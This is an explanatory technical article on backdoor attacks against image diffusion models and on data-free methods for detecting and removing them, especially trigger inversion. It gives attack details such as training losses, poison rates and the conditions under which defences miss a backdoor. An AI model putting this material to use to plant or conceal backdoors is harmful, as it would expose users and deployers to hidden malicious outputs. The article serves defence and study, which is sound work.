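# Detecting and removing backdoors in diffusion models without clean data

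## Diffusion models, backdoors and what the defender has

A diffusion model is a machine-learning model that makes images, and sometimes sound or video, by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at a time. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker has trained into the model. The model generates normally unless its input contains a secret pattern, in which case it produces an output the attacker chose. Researchers showed in 2022 that attackers can backdoor image diffusion models, and the first method for finding and removing these backdoors came about a year later. That method and several later ones work without real training images, which is useful because people who download a model often do not have its training data.

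### How a diffusion model works

Training begins by spoiling images. Take an image x_0, with its pixel values scaled to lie between −1 and 1, and mix it with Gaussian noise ε: one random number per pixel value, drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, set out the design, DDPM for short, that most of the work on backdoors starts from. They used T = 1,000 levels of mixing. Each level is a timestep t, and the noisy image at timestep t is

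x_t = √(ᾱ_t) · x_0 + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

The number ᾱ_t comes from a fixed schedule. Each timestep adds noise with a small variance β_t, which Ho and colleagues increased linearly from 0.0001 to 0.02. If α_t = 1 − β_t, then ᾱ_t is the product of all the α values up to timestep t. At t = 500, this schedule gives the image a weight of about 0.28 and the noise a weight of about 0.96. By t = 1,000, the image's weight has dropped to roughly 0.006, so x_T is almost entirely noise.

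Because the formula jumps straight to any timestep, a training step is cheap. The trainer picks an image, a random timestep and some fresh noise, mixes them, and has a neural network estimate the noise in the mixture. This network is the noise predictor, written ε_θ, where θ stands for its weights. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss

L = E[ ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t)‖² ]

which is the average squared distance between the noise that went in and the noise the network estimated.

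Generation runs in the opposite direction. It starts from pure noise x_T and repeats one step for t = T down to 1:

x_{t−1} = (1/√α_t) · [ x_t − ((1 − α_t)/√(1 − ᾱ_t)) · ε_θ(x_t, t) ] + σ_t · z

The square bracket subtracts a portion of the predicted noise, the factor in front restores the scale, and σ_t · z adds a small amount of fresh noise z (none at the final step). The result at timestep 0 is a new image. Defences against backdoors rely on being able to sample the starting noise, whose distribution is public, and to read the noise predictor's estimate at every timestep.

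A sampler is the rule for moving from one timestep to the next. Fast samplers such as DDIM skip timesteps, which speeds up generation but loses some quality (Truong, Dang and Le, *Attacks and Defenses for Generative Diffusion Models*, 2024). Latent diffusion runs the same process on a compressed version of the image, which a separate, already trained network then expands into pixels. Text conditioning steers the result with a prompt. An encoder turns the words into vectors, and layers inside the noise predictor blend those vectors into each prediction (Wei, Yuan and colleagues, *Responsible Diffusion*, 2025). Unconditional models take no prompt or other guidance.

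### Trigger, target and poison rate

In the running example in *Elijah* (An, Chou and colleagues, 2023), a backdoored model generates a picture of a pink hat when the starting noise has a white square stamped in the bottom right corner, whatever the rest of the noise looks like. Without the square, the same model generates an ordinary image. The white square is the trigger, the pattern on the noise or in the prompt that activates the backdoor. The hat is the target, the output the attacker wants. The poison rate is the share of the training data that the attacker has altered to link the trigger to the target.

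Chou, Chen and Ho (2022), in *How to Backdoor Diffusion Models?*, built an early attack of this kind, called BadDiffusion. Their attacker wants a model that performs as well as a clean one on ordinary noise and reliably produces the target on triggered noise. Altering the training images is not enough to achieve this, so the attacker also changes the training loss. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32 × 32 images, a poison rate of 5% was enough in most settings. On 256 × 256 photographs of faces, where the trigger was a pair of eyeglasses and the target was a cat, 20% was enough. The attacker does not have to train a model from scratch. Chou and colleagues fine-tuned clean models that Google had published, usually for 50 passes over the data on CIFAR-10, although 10 passes were enough in some cases.

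If a model takes prompts, an attacker can also hide the trigger in the prompt. In the EvilEdit attack, which *Backdoor Sentinel* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) uses as a test case, the phrase "beautiful dog" produces a zebra. *BackdoorDM* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of attacks and defences, sorts backdoor targets into five types: a fixed image, a patch pasted onto an otherwise normal image, an added object, a replaced object and an imposed style. The pink hat is a fixed image, the easiest type to define and measure.

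### How a backdoored model reaches its users

A backdoor usually reaches a user through a downloaded model. In the scenario of Chou and colleagues, a user downloads a model from an online repository, generates some images, computes a quality score and accepts the model if the score matches the one the publisher advertised. This check misses the backdoor because the images are all generated from noise without the trigger. Poisoning may even improve the score. On CIFAR-10, models with poison rates under 30% scored better than the clean model they came from, and on face photographs a model with a 50% poison rate improved the score by about a tenth.

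An and colleagues carry the story one step further.

**Example – A start-up builds on a downloaded model**

A start-up downloads a diffusion model, fine-tunes it and sells access to it as an image service, not knowing that the model contains a backdoor. An attacker who knows the trigger uses it to make the service produce an offensive or illegal picture. The start-up loses business and may face prosecution.

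Fine-tuning a backdoored model on clean data does not necessarily remove the backdoor. When An and colleagues fine-tuned models carrying the BadDiffusion backdoor on a tenth of the clean training data, noise containing the trigger still produced the attacker's target almost every time. They also describe a less obvious harm, in which a developer uses a backdoored model's output to train another system, such as one that reads facial expressions, and the attacker biases that system through the generated faces.

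An outsider needs only a text box to activate a prompt trigger. Activating a noise trigger requires some control over the starting noise, which many services would not offer. In inpainting, the repair of damaged pictures, the trigger can instead be in the picture that the user uploads.

The defender may be the company itself or someone with much less access. *UFID* (Guan, Hu and colleagues, 2024) considers customers who can use a model only through an online interface. Wang and colleagues propose an auditor, either a government agency or a platform that distributes models. The auditor cannot see the weights, because the company treats them as a trade secret, but a contract requires the company to share the noise predictions the model makes while generating.

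### Why classifier defences do not carry over

Backdoors in image classifiers have been studied for longer than those in diffusion models, and many defences exist. *Neural Cleanse*, by Wang, Yao and colleagues, is one of the standard ones. For each label, it searches for the smallest pattern that makes the classifier assign that label to images of every other class. In a clean classifier, this pattern is fairly large for every label. In a backdoored classifier, the trigger already acts as a shortcut to the attacker's label, so the pattern for that label is abnormally small. An outlier test on the pattern sizes then reveals the backdoor and its target label. The defender needs the trained network and a set of correctly labelled images.

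An and colleagues illustrate the procedure with a classifier that tells cats from dogs. To look for a trigger that means "cat", the defender adds a candidate pattern to a batch of dog pictures and adjusts it until the network classifies them as cats. None of these steps has a counterpart in a diffusion model. The output is a picture, so there is no label to flip and no classification error to minimise. The input is noise, so the defender has no images of a victim class, such as the dog pictures, on which to try the candidate. Without a list of labels, the defender also can't compare pattern sizes between labels.

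Some classifier defences directly count how often a candidate trigger works, and flag the classifier if the trigger flips, say, 90% of the labels. This also fails for diffusion models, because a trigger works when the model generates the target, and the defender does not know what the target is.

Screening individual inputs is difficult for two further reasons. Guan and colleagues point out that a backdoored diffusion model may produce any picture of a cat, or any picture with some forbidden theme, so the defender cannot rely on seeing the same output repeatedly. The trigger may also be in noise, text or another kind of input, whereas the trigger for a classifier backdoor is normally only in images.

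Chou and colleagues tried one classifier defence, Adversarial Neuron Pruning, which assumes that certain changes to a backdoored classifier's weights make it default to the attacker's chosen class. They perturbed the weights of BadDiffusion models to see whether the target picture would appear. The result depended heavily on the settings. Doubling the learning rate from 0.0001 to 0.0002 made the error between the recovered picture and the true target rise sharply. Chou and colleagues could measure this error because they had planted the target themselves, but a real defender wouldn't know the target and so couldn't tell a good setting from a bad one.

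Unlike a classifier, however, a diffusion model can generate images. A backdoored one still works well on untriggered noise, so the defender can use the images it generates from that noise as training data.

### What the defender may have

Methods for finding and removing backdoors differ a good deal in their assumptions. The table separates the kinds of access from the kinds of material a defender may have, with one example of each.

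| Resource | What it means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Weights (white-box access) | The defender can run the noise predictor on any input, copy it and retrain it | An and colleagues assume this throughout |
| Noise logs (grey-box access) | The defender sees the noise predictions from each timestep, but no weights | The auditor in *Backdoor Sentinel* |
| Outputs only (black-box access) | The defender submits inputs and sees finished images | Guan and colleagues |
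| Real clean images | Genuine, unpoisoned images from the training distribution | An and colleagues try repair with 10% of the training set |
| Synthetic clean images | Images that the suspect model generates from untriggered noise | An and colleagues use the same number in place of the real ones |
| Benign prompts | Prompts known to carry no trigger | The auditor in *Backdoor Sentinel* receives 500 clean samples |
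| Clean reference models | Other models known to be free of backdoors | An and colleagues set detection thresholds with them |
| Known backdoored models | Models that carry a backdoor from some other, familiar attack | An and colleagues train a detector on them alongside clean models |

When a paper advertises a defence "without clean samples" or "without real data", it normally rules out only the real clean images in the table. An and colleagues say that their framework can work without any real clean data, which is right in the narrow sense that the search for the trigger uses only random noise and the repair can use synthetic images. But deciding whether a model is backdoored still requires a collection of clean reference models. They had 151, some downloaded and some they trained themselves on clean datasets, so real images were needed to train the reference models, though not to check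 the suspect model. A small company with one unusual model and nothing similar to compare it with could find reference models harder to get than clean images.

Using synthetic images also assumes that the suspect model still does its ordinary job well, which attackers have good reason to ensure. Benign prompts are easier to obtain, but someone has to vouch for them, and in the auditing arrangement of Wang and colleagues, the company under audit does so. Their repair method also needs a second image generator that behaves normally on the suspicious prompt. They used Stable Diffusion v1.4, a public text-to-image model, and suggest that inspecting a small number of its images is enough to check this.

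### Measuring detection and repair

Model-level detection checks whether a model contains a backdoor. A company would do this once, before deployment. Input-level detection checks whether a particular noise input or prompt carries a trigger. It runs on every request, so speed matters much more. Wrongly flagging 5% of clean cases would mean rejecting a few sound models at the model level, but at the input level it would mean refusing one in twenty clean requests for as long as the service runs. The benchmark by Lin and colleagues uses these terms differently. Its "model-level" defences remove backdoors, and its "input-level" defences include checks on candidate models.

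For either kind of detection, the true positive rate is the share of backdoors, or of triggered inputs, that the detector flags. It means little without the false positive rate, the share of clean cases flagged by mistake, because a detector that flags everything catches every backdoor. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not require choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen triggered case gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect separation.

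Repair needs two kinds of measurement, one for the backdoor and one for the ordinary images. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered generations that match the target. For a fixed target image, An and colleagues count a match when the mean squared error, the average squared difference between pixel values, falls below a set threshold. They also report the structural similarity index (SSIM), which rises as two images become more alike, so a successful repair lowers it. Neither mean squared error nor SSIM suits a target such as "any zebra", so Lin and colleagues have an image classifier or the AI model GPT-4o judge whether the target has appeared. The ASR before repair also varies between attacks. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the untreated EvilEdit model had an ASR of only 0.468, against 1.000 for two of the other attacks, which left a defence less to remove.

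The Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) is used to track the quality of ordinary images. It uses features from an image-recognition network to measure how far a batch of generated images is from a reference set, and lower is better. The score depends on the reference set. On CIFAR-10, Ho and colleagues scored 3.17 against the training images and 5.24 against the test images with the same model. Chou and colleagues compare against training images, while Wang and colleagues, in the auditing work, compare against the output of a clean model. Wang and colleagues also compute a separate FID for triggered prompts to see how much of the backdoor is left. An and colleagues report only the relative change in FID between the backdoored model and the repaired one, from 2,048 images each. FID scores from different papers are therefore rarely comparable, and it is safer to rely on the change within a single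 experiment.

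## How a backdoor shifts the denoising process

A backdoored diffusion model learns to turn pure noise into an image as usual, but it also learns a second denoising process that turns noise centred on the trigger into the attacker's target. To create this second process, the attacker defines how the target gradually becomes triggered noise, then derives what the noise predictor must output to reverse it. Learning the second process changes the network's predictions in a way that a defender can look for without real images.

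### The route from target to trigger

Write y for the target, r for the trigger and ε for standard Gaussian noise. At timestep t, the noisy image on the attacker's route is

x_t* = a(t) · y + b(t) · ε + c(t) · r

Ordinary training uses the same formula with a real image in place of y and no trigger term. The attacker chooses the three weights so that the noised image is only the target at timestep 0 and almost entirely noise and trigger at timestep T.

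Three attacks that put the trigger in the noise fit this formula. BadDiffusion and *TrojDiff* (Chen, Song and Li, 2023) appeared at about the same time, and *VillanDiffusion* (Chou, Chen and Ho, 2023) generalises BadDiffusion to other kinds of diffusion model and to faster samplers.

| Attack | a(t), on the target | b(t), on the noise | c(t), on the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion | √ᾱ_t | √(1 − ᾱ_t) | 1 − √ᾱ_t |
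| TrojDiff | √ᾱ_t | γ · √(1 − ᾱ_t) | (1 − γ) · √(1 − ᾱ_t) |
| VillanDiffusion | α̂(t) | β̂(t) | ρ̂(t) |

In BadDiffusion, the weights on the target and the trigger add up to 1, so during generation the trigger fades exactly as fast as the target appears. TrojDiff adds a number γ, between 0 and 1, that sets how strongly the trigger is blended with the noise. This blending keeps the values close to the model's normal range and allows the trigger to be either a whole picture, such as Hello Kitty, or a small patch.

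VillanDiffusion doesn't fix the three weights in advance. The targeted model determines the first two, and the attacker chooses the third. The method therefore also covers score-based models, a related family in which the image keeps its full weight while the added noise grows until it hides the image. Truong and colleagues explain that the two earlier attacks don't extend to these models because both start from a forward step chosen by hand for one type of model and derive everything else from it.

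In BadDiffusion's training, r is a clean training image with the trigger pasted on, for example a face wearing the eyeglasses. At generation time, the attacker adds only the eyeglasses to the noise. The calculations below treat r as the trigger alone, which is accurate for the pixels the trigger covers.

### What the noise predictor learns to return

For BadDiffusion, the required output follows from a short piece of algebra. Subtract r from both sides of the forward formula:

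x_t* − r = √ᾱ_t · (y − r) + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

This is the ordinary formula for mixing an image with noise, except that the "image" is now y − r. The ordinary denoising step therefore works on x_t* − r. Writing out that step and moving r back to the right-hand side gives, apart from the fresh noise,

x_{t−1}* = (1/√α_t) · [ x_t* − (1 − √α_t) · r − ((1 − α_t)/√(1 − ᾱ_t)) · ε ]

The middle term in the bracket is new. An unmodified sampler has no such term, because all it subtracts is a multiple of the noise predictor's output. The output must therefore include the trigger correction as well as the noise:

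ε_θ(x_t*, t) = ε + λ_t · r, where λ_t = √(1 − ᾱ_t) / (1 + √α_t)

The number λ_t is the shift coefficient. Chou and colleagues reach the same result by a longer derivation and build it into BadDiffusion's training loss. The loss for clean samples is unchanged. For poisoned samples, the loss is the squared distance between the model's output and ε + λ_t · r.

The papers' formulas contain two inconsistencies. Next to the loss, Chou and colleagues restate the noisy input with a trigger weight of √(1 − ᾱ_t), but the process they define gives 1 − √ᾱ_t. The appendix of *Elijah* gives BadDiffusion's shift coefficient a denominator of α_t − 1, which makes the coefficient negative. It is positive in the derivation above and in BadDiffusion's loss, and An and colleagues use a positive value when they search for triggers. The minus sign is either a slip or a different convention.

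With the standard DDPM schedule, BadDiffusion's numbers work out as follows.

| Timestep | Target weight in the input | Trigger weight in the input | Shift coefficient λ_t in the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.006 | 0.994 | 0.50 |
| 500 | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| 100 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.16 |

At timestep 100, the network has to output about three times as much of the trigger as its input contains. It can do this by responding to the target rather than the trigger, because the target is almost fully visible by then. A defender would not reproduce these conditions by adding the trigger to an ordinary, nearly finished image.

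TrojDiff trains the model to predict plain ε, even though the input contains the trigger. Averaged over many noise samples, the output on triggered input is therefore zero, and so is the shift coefficient. A modified sampler removes the trigger using a correction that depends on k_t, the weight of the trigger added at each forward step. TrojDiff computes k_t numerically and reports no analytic solution. However, subtracting √α_t times its condition for timestep t − 1 from its condition for timestep t gives k_t = √(1 − ᾱ_t) − √α_t · √(1 − ᾱ_{t−1}).

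This design requires the attacker to control the sampler as well as the starting noise. If a TrojDiff model ran with the ordinary sampler, nothing would cancel the trigger at the first step, and rescaling would make it about 1% stronger.

Truong and Le (2025), in *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models*, give a different formula for TrojDiff, which comes to about 0.50 · (1 − γ) at timestep T. They derive it by matching TrojDiff's forward process to the ordinary sampling step, which TrojDiff does not use on triggered input. The formula therefore describes what the network would have to return if the attack relied on an unmodified sampler.

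**VillanDiffusion.** The DDPM sampler adds a little fresh noise at each step, while many faster samplers, including the usual form of DDIM, add none. In mathematical terms, the first kind solves a stochastic differential equation and the second an ordinary one. In the ordinary equation, the network's output counts for half as much, so the trigger correction inside it has to be twice as large. With BadDiffusion's weights, the general formula becomes

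ε_θ(x_t*, t) = ε + (2/(1 + ζ)) · λ_t · r

where ζ is 1 for samplers that add noise and 0 for those that don't.

BadDiffusion's results show how much the factor of two matters. With a stop-sign trigger, a matching target and a 10% poison rate, the mean squared error between the output and the target was 0.009 with the ordinary sampler. With DDIM, the backdoor almost stopped working, and the error rose to 0.128, close to a clean model's 0.148. Chou and colleagues first attributed this to faster samplers dropping an assumption about how one step depends on the last, but *VillanDiffusion* attributes it to the missing factor. Truong and Le's formula for VillanDiffusion leaves the factor out, so it gives about 0.50 at timestep T even for samplers that need 1.00.

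VillanDiffusion can also hide the trigger in a text prompt. The loss for that version does not contain r. When the prompt contains the trigger, the network learns to predict only the noise added to the target.

### The first denoising step in numbers

At timestep T of the standard schedule, ᾱ_T is about 0.00004 and √α_T is about 0.98995. At a pixel where the trigger has the value 1, triggered noise averages 1 over a batch, while ordinary noise averages 0.

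The best possible clean noise predictor, the one that minimises the ordinary training loss, returns the expected noise given its input:

(x_T − √ᾱ_T · expected image) / √(1 − ᾱ_T)

The image has a weight of 0.006 and pixel values between −1 and 1, so it can change each input pixel by at most 0.006. The predictor treats the rest of the input, including the trigger, as noise. Its average output at this pixel is about 1.

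A BadDiffusion model learns to shift its prediction by √(1 − ᾱ_T)/(1 + √α_T) = 0.99998/1.98995, or about 0.5025, times the pattern. An ideal clean model's prediction also moves with any pattern, so a shift is not suspicious in itself. BadDiffusion is recognisable because its prediction moves only about half as far as the clean model's.

The backdoored prediction is about half the clean one because that value keeps the trigger in place through the sampler's next calculation. The sampler multiplies the prediction by 0.02, subtracts the result from the input and divides by 0.98995. With the clean prediction, the average at this pixel becomes 0.98/0.98995, or about 0.99, so the trigger starts to fade. With the backdoored prediction, it becomes 0.98995/0.98995, which is 1.

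A difference of 1% per step accumulates. By timestep 500, about 2% of the trigger would remain if a clean predictor kept treating the whole input as noise, compared with 72% on BadDiffusion's trajectory. The 2% is approximate because a clean network would by then also be detecting parts of an image in its input.

The same calculation for the other attacks gives the following.

| Noise predictor | Sampler the attack is designed for | Average prediction per unit of trigger in the input |
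|---|---|---|
| Ideal clean model | None | 1.00 |
| BadDiffusion | Ordinary, adds noise | 0.50 |
| VillanDiffusion | Fast, adds no noise | 1.005 |
| TrojDiff | Modified by the attacker | 0 |

The third row is a problem for a defender who looks only at the first step. At that step, a model backdoored for a fast sampler should respond to its trigger almost exactly as an ideal clean model would. The difference has to appear at later timesteps, or in the ways real networks depart from the ideal.

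Real networks may depart from it a good deal. The standard CIFAR-10 triggers in BadDiffusion measure 14 × 14 pixels. A white square of that size changes 588 values by 1 each, counting the three colour channels. This puts the input about 24 standard deviations from the centre of ordinary noise in the direction of the change. A clean network was not trained on anything like this, so its response could be some way from 1.

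An and colleagues chose 0.5 after testing coefficients from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 on some of their models and finding that 0.5 gave the best detection. Truong and Le later derived the formula and used it to explain why 0.5 works. In an ideal clean model, only a blank pattern shifts the average prediction by half the pattern's own value, so a search using a coefficient of 0.5 should find nothing there.

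### Starting noise, predictions and finished images

A triggered run differs from an ordinary one in its starting noise, the network's predictions and the finished images. In discussions of backdoors, "distribution shift" often refers to any of these differences, but a defender can learn different things from each.

The attacker's starting noise has a mean of r instead of 0. This can help identify a suspicious input, but it is not evidence about the model, because the noise would have the same mean if the attacker fed it to a clean model. TrojDiff's blending leaves a further sign by reducing the variance of the noise to γ². With γ at 0.6, for example, the variance would be 0.36 instead of 1.

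The network's predictions are evidence about the model only when compared with what a clean network would predict for the same input. An and colleagues' notation makes this harder to see because it uses the same coefficient for the shift in the partly denoised image and the shift in the predicted noise. At the first step of a BadDiffusion run, however, the partly denoised image contains about 0.99 of the trigger, while the predicted noise contains 0.50 of it.

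The backdoor's effect is clearest in the finished images, which all converge on one picture. When Chou and colleagues used a grey box as the trigger and an image of a hat as the target, a clean model's outputs had a mean squared error of 0.241 from the target. The error fell to 0.007 with a 10% poison rate and to about 0.00001 with 20%, which made the outputs practically identical to the target. Chen and colleagues report errors of around 0.0001 when TrojDiff targets a single image.

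Almost none of this collapse is visible at the start. Given the noise ε plus the trigger, an ideal BadDiffusion network returns approximately

ε + 0.5025 · r + 0.0064 · (r − y)

The target y has a weight of less than 1% in the first prediction, so this prediction contains very little information about the picture that the trigger produces. It can help a defender find the trigger, but the defender has to continue the generation to see the target.

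### Trigger shift and target shift

Truong and Le's defence, PureDiffusion, uses two of these traces. The *trigger shift* is the part of the change proportional to the trigger. The attacker's forward process adds a little of the trigger at each timestep, and denoising removes it. The *target shift* is the gradual appearance of the target over the same steps. In the technical part of their paper, Truong and Le call the target shift the content shift. They also swap the letters b and c, using b for the trigger and c for the noise.

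The amount of trigger in the image changes only slightly in a single step. In BadDiffusion, the change is (1 − √α_t) · r, or about 0.01 · r at timestep T. The shift in the network's prediction is 50 times larger, because the sampler multiplies the prediction by only 0.02 before subtracting it. The prediction is therefore a much better place to look for the trigger than the change from one noisy image to the next.

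Truong and Le approximate the whole prediction as λ_t · r and treat everything else as noise. This is a poor approximation for a single prediction, since ε is usually larger than the trigger term. It becomes reasonable after averaging over many starting noises, because ε averages to zero. They also estimated the shift coefficients of backdoored models with several combinations of trigger and target. The curves varied slightly but kept the same shape, with the strongest signal in the early denoising steps. This agrees with the formula for λ_t, which depends only on the noise schedule.

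The target shift can be detected by comparing two runs. Suppose two triggered runs have reached noisy images x and x′ at the same timestep. Both are heading for the same target, so whatever differs between them must be noise. An ideal backdoored network's predictions then differ by exactly

(x − x′) / √(1 − ᾱ_t)

In two ordinary runs, some of the difference between the noisy images comes from the pictures that are forming, such as a frog and a lorry, and a good network does not remove that part. The two cases look nearly the same at timestep T, where the image has a weight of just 0.006, but they differ more as denoising continues. This test does not need a shift coefficient, so it avoids the disagreements over λ_t, but it requires both runs to be forming the same picture.

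### What the defences assume

The defences turn this mathematics into four working assumptions. The attacks' training formulas support them to different degrees.

- *The shift is linear in the trigger.* An and colleagues model the difference between triggered and clean means as a coefficient times the trigger, and they justify this by the results they get. BadDiffusion's loss fixes the response only for the attacker's own trigger. It does not determine how the network responds to half the trigger, or to the many wrong patterns that a search tries along the way. The difference in means also includes the target, which has a negligible weight at timestep T but a weight of 0.28 by timestep 500. The assumption is therefore safest at the first denoising step.

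- *The shift is present at every step.* An and colleagues tested this by playing the attacker. In one attempt they suppressed the shift at timestep T, and in another they trained that timestep only on clean data and introduced the shift from T − 1 onwards. Neither produced a working backdoor. They explain the second failure by saying that timestep T did not supply the shift that the next step needed. But an ideal clean step would pass on 99% of the trigger, so this can't be the whole explanation. Two failed attempts do not rule out a more careful attacker. TrojDiff already breaks the assumption in one sense, because its input shifts at every step while its average prediction does not shift at all.

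- *The shift is large enough to measure.* Averaging 100 predictions, the batch size An and colleagues use for 32 × 32 images, reduces the random variation at each pixel to about 0.1. For a trigger value of 1, the gap between the backdoored and clean responses is 0.5, or five times that variation. For a trigger value of 0.1, the gap is 0.05, and one pixel would need about 10,000 predictions to stand out as clearly. Combining many pixels helps, but some attacks deliberately keep the trigger faint.

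- *One trigger leads to one target.* Defences that look for suspiciously similar images depend on this, and so does the comparison between two runs. It holds for BadDiffusion's fixed pictures. The formulas do not require it, however, because y can be a different image each time the attacker trains on a poisoned sample, and TrojDiff can aim at a whole category of images.

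## Recovering the trigger from the first denoising step

Trigger inversion starts with a random pattern, measures how far the model's response differs from the response a trigger should produce, and adjusts the pattern to reduce the difference. An and colleagues introduced the first such search for diffusion models as the opening stage of Elijah. The search uses only the network's prediction at timestep T, where the target is almost invisible and the trigger shift is easiest to isolate.

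### From a condition on every timestep to one loss

Write τ (tau) for the candidate pattern, to keep it apart from the true trigger r. At any timestep, An and colleagues assume that triggered and clean runs differ on average by a multiple of the trigger, and that a denoising step preserves this relation while changing the multiple. A pattern with this property satisfies

E[ε_θ(x_t + λ_t · τ, t)] − E[ε_θ(x_t, t)] = λ_{t−1} · τ

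where x_t comes from a clean run and E is the average over many such runs. The full inversion loss is the size of the gap between the two sides, averaged over all timesteps.

An and colleagues then simplify it. The noise in a clean input has mean 0, so a good noise predictor's output also averages to about 0, and the second term drops out. They also keep only timestep T. There the clean input is plain Gaussian noise ε and the triggered input is ε + τ, so the multiple on the input side is 1 by definition. This leaves

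L(τ) = ‖E[ε_θ(ε + τ, T)] − λ · τ‖

where λ is the shift coefficient that the defender expects to see in the prediction. The search looks for the τ that makes L smallest.

The defender can compute this loss without any images, because the noise comes from a public distribution and the predictions come from the suspect model. Computing it at earlier stages of the forward process would not require real images either, since the model can produce partly denoised ones. But getting samples at timestep 500 would take 500 denoising steps, and the defender would also need the right multiple for that timestep.

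Some networks predict something other than noise, and their output on clean input may not average to 0. For these networks, An and colleagues keep the second term and subtract ε_θ(ε, T).

### Running the search

The defender first sets each value in τ to a random number between 0 and 1. For each update, the defender draws a batch of noise, adds τ to every sample, runs the network once at timestep T and averages the predictions. The defender then computes how the loss would change with each value in τ and moves τ in the direction that lowers the loss. The network's weights stay fixed, but the defender needs access to them to compute this gradient.

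| Setting | Value in *Elijah* |
|---|---|
| Optimiser | Adam, a standard method that adapts the step size for each value |
| Learning rate | 0.1 |
| Length of search | 100 epochs for DDPM and score-based models; 10 for latent diffusion models and for models attacked through samplers that add no noise |
| Batch size | 100 at 32 × 32 pixels, 50 at 128 × 128, 20 at 256 × 256 |
| Shift coefficient λ | 0.5 |

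In the pseudocode, an epoch is a single update. A search on a 32 × 32 DDPM model therefore needs gradient computations and 10,000 predictions, as many predictions as the full 1,000-step sampler needs to generate ten images. Larger batches would estimate the average better, but An and colleagues ran out of GPU memory on the larger models.

The ten-epoch searches can shift each value by about 1 at most, because Adam changes it by roughly the learning rate per update and makes only ten updates. A value that starts at 0.5 can reach 1 or 0, but not −1.

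### Why a coefficient of 0.5 suits BadDiffusion

At timestep T, an ideal clean network returns any added pattern in full on average, while a BadDiffusion network returns about half of its trigger. If a network returns k times the pattern, the loss is |k − λ| times the pattern's size. The table gives |k − λ| for three choices of λ, using the response factors k calculated earlier.

| Network and pattern | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 |
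|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal clean model, any pattern | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| BadDiffusion, its own trigger | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| VillanDiffusion for samplers that add no noise, its own trigger | 1.01 | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| TrojDiff, its own trigger | 0.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Suppose τ is 1 at some pixel and λ is 0.5, so the loss compares the network's average prediction there with 0.5. A BadDiffusion network whose trigger is also 1 at that pixel predicts about 0.5, so the search keeps τ at 1. A clean network predicts about 1, so the next update lowers τ.

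With λ = 1, the clean network would match the expected value at every pixel, whatever the pattern, so a search on a clean model could stop at its random starting point with a nearly perfect score. On a BadDiffusion model, the same setting would penalise the real trigger and push the search away from it.

For VillanDiffusion, no choice of λ makes the ideal first-step loss informative. At λ = 0.5, TrojDiff's trigger does no better than an arbitrary pattern in a clean model. The TrojDiff figures are less certain than the others. TrojDiff trains the network on triggered noise of reduced variance, but Elijah's search adds its pattern to noise of full variance, so the training doesn't directly determine how the network responds during the search.

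An and colleagues nevertheless report detecting nearly all the backdoors from all three attacks. Their success with BadDiffusion is expected from the table, but their success with the other two must depend on how real networks differ from the ideal.

### The blank pattern

The loss has a trivial solution in which τ is 0 everywhere. The expected shift is then 0 and the average prediction is about 0, so this blank pattern scores almost perfectly for every λ. This happens in both clean and backdoored models, and Elijah's loss does not penalize it. A blank result is correct for a clean model, but for a backdoored one it means the search missed the trigger.

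BadDiffusion's training may explain why the search can avoid this. The network learns from both ordinary and triggered noise, so its best prediction depends on which kind the input is more likely to be. With a 14 × 14 white square as the trigger, the two distributions are so far apart that an ideal network would switch abruptly from its clean response to its backdoored one when the input contained about half the trigger.

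Scaling up the white square moves τ from blank to the full trigger. Minimizing the loss moves τ back towards 0 if it is below the halfway point and towards r if it is above. In between, the loss rises to about a fifth of the trigger's size, apart from a narrow dip at the switch. Elijah's random starting values average 0.5, which puts the search almost exactly at the halfway point for a white square. For a trigger made mostly of negative values, the search would start on the wrong side, where the blank pattern is the nearest solution. Real networks probably change more gradually, but the calculation is a good reason to repeat the search from several starting points. An and colleagues generally ran it once per model.

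A later defence, *TERD* by Mo, Huang and colleagues (2024), subtracts a small multiple of the pattern's size from its loss. This lowers the loss slightly for larger patterns, so the blank pattern is no longer the default solution.

Elijah's searches on clean models do not seem to end at the blank pattern either, contrary to the ideal prediction that they would find nothing. An and colleagues observe that the recovered pattern usually makes a clean model generate poor images unlike its training data, which a blank pattern would not do.

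### Noise in a one-step estimate

The search estimates the true average from a batch. With 100 samples, the estimate is off by about 0.1 per value, which adds up to about 5.5 across the 3,072 values of a 32 × 32 colour image. Even the true BadDiffusion trigger would therefore have a loss of about 5.5 instead of 0. The loss would still be clearly higher, at about 13, if the network responded to the white square as a clean model does.

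On 256 × 256 images, the margin is much smaller. With only 20 samples and 196,608 values, the random part of the loss is about 99. A trigger with the value 1 would have to cover about a fifth of the image for the gap between clean and backdoored responses to contribute as much as the noise. The final loss is therefore poor evidence of whether the search succeeded.

The errors affect the search less than the final score because each update samples new noise, so they partly cancel over the run. In An and colleagues' tests with TrojDiff, Elijah detected backdoors whose triggers were white squares of only 3 × 3 pixels.

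The defender knows each noise sample ε, so they could remove much of the noise by subtracting the prediction on ε alone from the prediction on ε + τ. In an ideal clean network, the two predictions differ by almost exactly τ for any ε. An and colleagues use this subtraction for networks that do not predict noise. For noise predictors, they drop it because the subtracted prediction has a true average of 0, but its average over a batch of 20 or 100 is not 0. Keeping the subtraction would require a second prediction per sample.

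However, more samples can't supply information that the first step lacks. Truong and Le attribute Elijah's failures on harder triggers to its use of that step alone, which ignores the shifts at every other timestep.

### Choosing a coefficient for an unknown attack

An and colleagues chose 0.5 through a grid search. To repeat it, a defender needs a set of models, some with backdoors, and must already know which ones have them. The search for τ uses no images, but its most important setting is based on experience with existing attacks.

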